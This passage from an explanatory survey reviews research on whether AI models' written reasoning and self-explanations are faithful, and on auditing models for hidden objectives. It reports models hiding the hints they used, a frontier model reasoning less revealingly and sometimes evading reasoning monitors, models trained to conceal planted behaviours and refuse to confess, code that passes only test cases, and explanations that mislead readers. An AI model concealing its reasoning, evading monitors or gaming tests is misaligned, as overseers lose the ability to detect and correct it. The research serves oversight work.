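Barez and colleagues want researchers to treat the written reasoning as a hypothesis about the model, much as Atrey and colleagues did with saliency maps. The hint experiment is the simplest test they recommend. A low acknowledgement rate is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate does not show that the rest of the text is accurate or complete.

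A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can delete a step, reword it or insert a mistake, then let the model finish from the altered text. If the answer stays the same however much they change, the reasoning probably did not produce it. But the altered text may be unlike anything the model would write itself, so the answer may change only because the text is unfamiliar. Atrey and colleagues saw the same difficulty in blurring an Atari screen.

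In the strictest test, researchers would find the activations inside the network that correspond to a written step, remove or replace them, and measure the effect on the later steps and the answer. Mini and colleagues intervened on the cheese channels in the same way. If a chain of thought passes, Barez and colleagues call it causal, which means that the steps it contains contributed to the answer, although others may be missing. They admit that detailed versions of this test take a lot of computation and are hard to apply to large models. To avoid running the test on every new text, researchers could train a second model on examples of causal and merely plausible reasoning, so that it could pick out the plausible kind.

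These tests do not always agree. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. When they ran it on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, it classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then tested the same texts by making the model unlearn one written step at a time and checking whether its answer changed. For the smallest model, at least half of the texts that they could examine contained a step whose removal changed the answer. A statistical analysis also showed that a hint could influence the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

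This fairly corrects the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it is less reassuring to someone trying to detect a wrong goal. In the trigonometry example, the derivation may well have helped the model reach 4, but it still concealed why the model was working toward that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also let each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ reasoning texts would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 texts. They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would never mention the hint. However, if each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent texts would mention it would be about 89%. Repeated runs would therefore help a designer who can do them, but someone with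 only one text would still miss the hint most of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for the hints in metadata or visual marks.

Barez and colleagues accept that the hint experiment can overstate the problem, but they argue that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is still dangerous where people rely on it.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

METR replies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that safety may not require a complete account of a model's reasoning. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but if a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the work has to appear there in some form. METR argues that the behaviour people worry about most, such as planning sabotage, is probably complex enough to need the scratchpad.

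To test this, METR gave three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B) maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a programmer's note gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, which is 54.

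METR measured the difficulty of each clue by the probability the model gave to the right solution when it could not write anything first. METR classed a clue as trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for all the models, which suggests that those tests measured the cases where reasoning is least informative.

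For the clues that did require written reasoning, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This is a strong result, but a run could pass by showing the steps without mentioning the clue. In METR's illustration, a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the text shows all the steps, although it gives a false source for them. By the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, the models were unreliable even on difficult clues.

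METR then tested whether another language model, OpenAI's o3, could detect the use of a clue anyway. It gave o3 the reasoning and the original problem, but not the clue. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on the trivial clues. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of which depend on a hint, if such a detector cleared an answer, the chance that the answer depended on a hint would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. The detector would also flag about 34 answers that did not depend on a hint, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

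This differs sharply from the 7.7% obtained by waiting for a model to acknowledge the hint. Reasoning can reveal a shortcut even when the model doesn't mention it, for example when the model struggles with a problem for a page and then suddenly produces the answer. Detection will probably be harder outside the test, though. Claude had ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them, which may also have made the models mention the hints more often. The runs without hints also used problems that the models could sometimes solve, and this difference in difficulty may have helped the detector.

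Evidence on reward hacking fits METR's distinction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often mention a hack in their reasoning when it takes several steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently leave out a simple one. However, Barez and colleagues note that even meaningless filler, like a row of dots, can improve a model's performance on some tasks. A model may therefore need to produce extra text even if that text doesn't have to be informative.

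It is also unclear whether a model's written reasoning would show a wrong goal. A model has to work out how to carry out a complicated plan, but it can act on a preference without working anything out. If it has learned to flatter its users, it can give the flattering answer directly, just as the maze agent could turn towards the top-right corner without calculating anything about the cheese. The written reasoning is therefore more likely to show how a model pursues a difficult aim than to show a slight bias towards one answer.

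### Reasoning in frontier models

Since METR's experiments, the most advanced models have become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), published when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. The technology site The Stack reported that the system card calls this a "substantial decrease". OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so.

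OpenAI reports that Astra is nevertheless better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may well be a real improvement. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the models' reasoning, a model with less revealing reasoning would get fewer flags without behaving any better. The two findings are therefore hard to interpret separately.

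In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, as Gizmodo noted. OpenAI says that keeping its models' reasoning monitorable is still a core goal, and that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on that reasoning.

Looped transformers could make the problem worse. In this design, which Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses, the network passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune that this did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in ways that people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to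 lead work on an industry standard. METR's case for reading the reasoning depends on models being unable to do hard tasks without writing, and fewer tasks will require writing as networks become able to work out more between one word and the next.

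## Whether a model's account of its choices predicts what it does next

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps predict its next answer, even when they cannot tell how the model reached the first. Suppose a model judges that a patient does not have heart disease and gives his age as the reason. If the explanation is right, the model should be more likely to change its answer for an older patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and found that the explanations improved predictions.

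### Predicting the answer to an altered question

The test measures simulatability, and a second language model makes the predictions:

1. The first model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The second model sees the question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts how the first model will answer the altered one.
3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
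4. The first model answers the altered question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the second model predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them. It has gained 6 correct predictions out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. For a model that is harder to predict, a rise from 60 to 72 would also give 30%. If explanations lowered the number from 80 to 76, the NSG would be −20%. The NSG measures only the net effect, so a rise from 80 to 86 could mean that the explanations corrected six mistakes, or corrected ten and caused four new ones.

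Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets. Three were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Three others covered people's incomes, whether employees would leave their jobs, and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The last consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every question had two possible answers. The altered question was another real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Some earlier tests had inserted random words or asked a language model to edit the case, which can produce medically implausible patients.

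The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and averaged the results over five predicting models. Explanations from all 18 models raised the share of correct predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gains ranged from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size and usefulness were not clearly related among proprietary models.

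Some of the remaining errors arise because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, whatever its explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this randomness as one reason to distrust tests that alter a model's input, and adds that a trivial change, such as removing a comma, can also alter the answer. Mayne and colleagues checked the effect of randomness by asking two models the same questions many times. Someone who always knew a model's most likely answer could have reached an NSG of at most 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The measured values were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. Oversensitivity to small changes would make a model harder to predict with or without an explanation, so it is unlikely to have produced the gains.

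### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior even if its writer knows nothing about how the model works. Any competent explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease will mention the symptoms that usually matter, and most models probably rely on those symptoms too. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG in each case.

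| Model family | Model's own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation better predicted what it did next, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models do not write out reasoning before they answer, so their advantage cannot come from having seen it.

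However, the other model's explanation provided 88–95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore comes from describing how a sensible model would decide, which any sensible model could do. The small remainder matters most for finding a wrong goal, because if a model had learned to rely on something odd, only its own explanation could reveal it.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Rates for the frontier models were about 7%, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

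In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so going straight would kill the women. By that principle, the car should still have gone straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices.

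Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The example is also not typical of the misleading explanations. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their sex or race was. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think most of these failures reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs the relevant facts, not an attempt to hide bias.

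They also note that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where one failure could be very serious, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to conceal anything. Because the altered questions are real cases from a dataset, two features that always occur together in the dataset will also occur together in the test, so an explanation that names the wrong one will predict just as well.

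### When people make the predictions

People seem to gain less from such explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, an older model, would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5% by the formula above. Descriptions of the next action likewise made people judging Pacman agents much more confident but not much more accurate.

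People's accuracy depended on how the follow-up question differed from the original. When it reversed an assumption, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. When it changed the context, they were right 76% of the time without explanations and 82% with them.

The study also found that people's predictions on these yes-or-no questions matched a language model's only about 60% of the time. A language model is therefore a doubtful substitute for a human reader, and people who read the same explanations may not achieve the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured.

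### Training models to name what influenced them

If explanations are only partly faithful, developers could try to train models to write better ones. They can't simply supply correct explanations to copy, because the same word may sway one model and have no effect on another. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, instead calculate a reward from the model's own behaviour:

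1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or phrase into the question and ask again. If the answer changes, count the insertion as an influence.
3. Have the model write several explanations of its second answer, and check whether each one mentions the insertion.
4. Reward an explanation if it mentions an insertion that was an influence, or leaves out one that was not.

In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model, asked why, answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the question adds that Jordan stayed late "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. An explanation that mentions only the colleague's workload would score nothing, even if it sounded sensible.

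If $I$ is 1 when the insertion changes the answer and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions it, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would earn the reward only half the time.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Some insertions were single words, such as "secretly", and others were opinions like those in the hint experiments, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They scored each model by the correlation, across a whole dataset, between the insertions' influence and the model's mention of them. The base models scored near zero, and reinforcement learning raised the scores considerably.

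| Type of insertion | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Opinions | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If half the insertions changed the model's answer and the two error rates were equal, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the model mentioned about 83% of the insertions that changed its answer and 17% of those that did not.

Cheah and colleagues also used a simpler method, training models on examples to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For single words, the correlation between these responses and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when the same models had to explain their answers, they often wrote that the word had made no difference, so learning to detect an influence evidently did not teach them to mention it. For opinions, the paper's text gives the same two scores for this simpler training as for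 reinforcement learning, although the two tests measure different things. This may be a reporting error, so the single-word results are safer to rely on.

The models trained by reinforcement learning also did well on questions from datasets they had not trained on, but they transferred much less well to a different kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on single words. If its two error rates were equal, that score would mean it mentioned about 59% of the insertions that influenced it and 41% of those that did not. Training on opinions did not help Llama with single words, and training on either kind did not help Qwen with the other.

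This limitation matters most for alignment because a designer can insert a teacher's opinion and check whether the model mentions it, but cannot do the same for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The method would be far more useful if models learned to report anything that influenced them. Cheah and colleagues read the 0.178 as suggestive evidence that Llama had partly learned to do this, but they cannot explain why it happened in only one model and one direction.

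There are also reasons to be cautious about the gains. The researchers measured influence once, before training, and kept using those results while the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's answers may have drifted towards the old results, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. They did not measure whether training made the models worse at answering questions. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, so a reader may get less context. Finally, the method counts an insertion as an influence only if it changes the answer, so it misses cases where a teacher's opinion makes the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway.

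### Training models to write what people approve of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead rewards models for answers that people prefer. Suppose a model chooses an answer because the user's teacher favours it. An explanation that gives this reason would earn the reward used by Cheah and colleagues, but a person comparing two explanations might well prefer a neat argument from the facts.

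*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more correct. People checked the models' answers to questions about long passages and the models' solutions to programming problems. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

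The researchers also tried rewarding models only for being correct, which meant giving the right answer in the reading task and writing a program that passed every test in the programming task. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training hadn't rewarded good explanations, and many people chose "unsure". This suggests that models can become more correct without becoming more persuasive, as well as the reverse.

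These results now look much less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The concern behind it remains, and in a post with the same title, the three researchers say they do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

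### How people respond to explanations of wrong answers

Whether it is dangerous to reward approval depends partly on how well people can spot a bad explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

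There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others saw a different kind of explanation with each answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

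Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data support this only weakly. Seeing the full reasoning barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers, and seeing the one-sided argument raised it by about four percentage points. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest among those who saw arguments for and against, at 40.9%. The groups were so small that this advantage is also uncertain.

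Participants said 83.0% of the time that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so any match with how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer would be a coincidence.

People accepted 66.0% of the answers that came with a one-sided argument, compared with 57.3% of those that came with arguments for and against. Yet their judgements were slightly more accurate when they saw both sides, at 60.4% compared with 58.3%. Training a model on these people's approval would therefore push it towards one-sided arguments.

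Other studies disagree about how much explanations mislead people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions could tell to some extent which ones to trust. Adding explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People also took longer to decide and were no more accurate on average. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction was wrong.

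*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its correct answers, 89.2% against 62.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less than the model's.

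The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to check an explanation. In the entrance exam study, the researchers chose problems that the participants could not solve, so the participants were less able to check the explanations. Developers will rely on explanations most when they have no other way to check a model's work, and those explanations may help less if developers cannot check them either. Even on the LSAT, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

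### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even using only feedback that is certain to be correct would not guarantee an honest model. Latent knowledge here means what a model knows about things that the people questioning it cannot observe.

In their example, a model learns to label computer programs as correct or faulty, using an engineer's labels as feedback. Let $Y$ be the truth about a program, $E$ the engineer's label and $D$ the model's label. The reward is

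$$U(D,E)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An honest model gives the label it considers most likely to be true. An "evaluation simulator" gives the label it expects the engineer to give. The two differ only when the engineer is wrong in a predictable way. If $o$ is everything the model observes about a program, the engineer's mistakes are learnable when, for some programs,

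$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid o)\neq\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o)$$

In words, the model's best guess about what the engineer will say differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training programs contain a subtle timing bug. The engineer always misses it and labels the other 900 programs correctly. A model that reports the bug scores 900 points, while one that predicts the engineer's labels scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the training feedback contains learnable mistakes, every model that maximises the reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not cause this problem. If the engineer mislabelled a random 5% of programs, the correct label would still be the best prediction of the engineer's label.

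The second theorem covers feedback without mistakes. If the developers remove the 100 programs with the timing bug, the engineer labels all the remaining programs correctly. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then both earn 900 points, so the reward cannot distinguish them. They behave differently only when given a program with the bug, perhaps after release. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general result about goal misgeneralisation. The truth and the engineer's opinion coincide throughout training, just as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun.

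Both theorems assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. The first theorem also assumes that the model makes a single decision that affects only its reward, and that it gives the best possible answers even when conditions change. Real language models do not satisfy these assumptions exactly.

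The second theorem depends most on the assumption that training is "indifferent", meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any model that does as well as possible in training. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows quickly, because an evaluation simulator is one of those models. Real training may favour some of these models over others, and it might favour honest ones if reporting the truth were simpler to learn than predicting an engineer's blind spots. The theorem shows that training could produce an evaluation simulator but doesn't give the probability that it will.

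The theorem also leaves room for methods that use more than a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

The reward that Cheah and colleagues designed avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone finding an explanation convincing, but it has a similar gap. During training, a model that reports every influence on its answers would earn the same reward as one that reports only the kinds of insertion the program checks for. The weak transfer from single words to opinions suggests that the trained models were closer to the second.

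## Whether explanations help someone find and repair a fault

Developers often want an explanation so that they can fix a fault. Rachum and colleagues therefore propose judging explanation methods by how well an agent performs after someone has used the explanations to repair it. This is a stricter test than satisfaction, fidelity or prediction, because the person repairing the agent has to change the right thing. For example, if the sock robot's family wrongly think it is looking for wicker, they might buy a plastic basket, and the robot would keep dropping socks under the window.

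A successful repair does not prove that the explanation helped. Developers can often find a fault by reading the code or running tests, and retraining sometimes fixes a fault that nobody has understood. If 14 of 20 developers repair the robot when given an explanation, and 13 of another 20 repair it with the same time and access but no explanation, the explanation has contributed very little. No such comparison was made for the repair of the Pong agent.

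### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether people can find faults in language models is an auditing game from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

This shows that people can sometimes discover a model's hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools matter. Researchers also cannot repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer. They have therefore started to use AI agents as investigators. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

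*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind. It uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is to praise everything that researchers at Anthropic show the model while treating other people normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stricter one. The models learned from fixed sets of examples rather than by acting and collecting reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about faults that arise in reinforcement learning.

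The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each audit had three steps:

1. The investigator questions the model, using ordinary chat and at most one additional tool or set of tools.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. A further language model checks whether any of the ten is right.

The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. The important comparison is with the investigator that could only chat.

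| Tool in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of continued texts | 58.0% |
| Batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the investigator receives all the results at once. Simulated user messages worked well on the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, this model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found the flattery through chat alone. After seeing the invented users, it compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the flattery in 15 of 16 audits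 of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

Tools that read or change the network's internal activity did worse than these three, but they were sometimes useful. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into features that people can label. In a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found features related to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits with this tool and 1 of 16 without it, compared with 15 of 16 with batches of continued texts.

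The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. For those models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

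If tools stop working when a model is better trained to conceal its behaviour, their success on easy models is poor evidence that they would work on a model that is actually hiding something. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training on a single narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in the network. A goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might leave fainter traces.

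### Why good evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often didn't use a good tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could ask a model to continue a text, it never did. This is probably why the version that supplied batches of results worked much better.

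Tools also distracted the investigators. Those that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering a model towards honesty was worse, because the model often confessed to faults it did not have and the investigators then pursued these false leads.

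Finally, the investigator could have the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Someone who already knew the answer would easily have recognised the clue, so it is risky to judge a tool by whether such a person finds its output informative.

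The success rates are generous in one respect, since one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. Every model in the study also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would flag a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included sound models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

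### Predicting decisions when the model misdescribes them

A tool for looking inside a network may seem useful only because it prompts the investigator to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Pando* that rules this out. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model learned a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give false explanations that named only facts the decision didn't use. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

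The investigator, a language model, received ten of the studied model's decisions and one tool's output for the same ten cases. It inferred a rule from them, and a second language model used the rule to predict the studied model's other 90 decisions. In the baseline, the investigator received only the ten decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each group of models.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
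|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading a model's explanations worked better than any internal tool when they were true, but slightly worse than having nothing when they were false. The only tools that helped when the explanations were false were gradients, which measure how strongly each fact affects the decision, and relevance patching, a related method that also scores each fact. The other tools made no reliable difference. They included the logit lens, which translates a network's unfinished calculations into words, and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the calculation.

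Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$0\le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

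The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already knows. If it reveals nothing new, the gain is zero. If $I$ is 0.005 (in natural units of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points. The zero on the left means that extra information can never hurt a perfect investigator, but it can hurt a real one, as the false leads from honesty steering show.

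The tools that failed mostly detected facts the network represented, whether or not its decision depended on them. For example, a network has to represent a car's colour to read the question, so a tool can detect the colour even if the decision doesn't depend on it. The identity of the fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether that fact affected the decision explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

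The gain of 3.7 to 6.4 points considerably understates how well relevance patching showed which facts mattered. For the models without explanation training, investigators with this tool averaged 78.4 out of 100 for naming the right facts, compared with 61.6 at baseline. They often knew which facts the model used but not the exact thresholds, such as how old a car had to be before the model rejected it. The tool was most useful when examples were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, its lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. This could matter for alignment, because developers may have very few examples of the situations that worry them most.

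However, a simple program did nearly as well as the best internal tool without looking inside the models. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes, which gave accuracies of 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% for the three groups. The program was built with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a decision tree. An investigator who doesn't know what form a wrong goal might take would lack that advantage.

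The test is artificial, since the models are small and the relevant facts are always on the list. Real audits should be harder, which makes the failure of most tools more worrying. An automated researcher tried 78 ways to improve the investigator over about 25 hours, but raised the accuracy of relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Correcting a web agent without explaining it

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) went beyond prediction and detection and tried to correct a fault that nobody had planted. They gave a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among the options.

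A linear probe could often predict that the model was about to invent an action before it wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model's internal activity using the direction a probe had learned. In their best result, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

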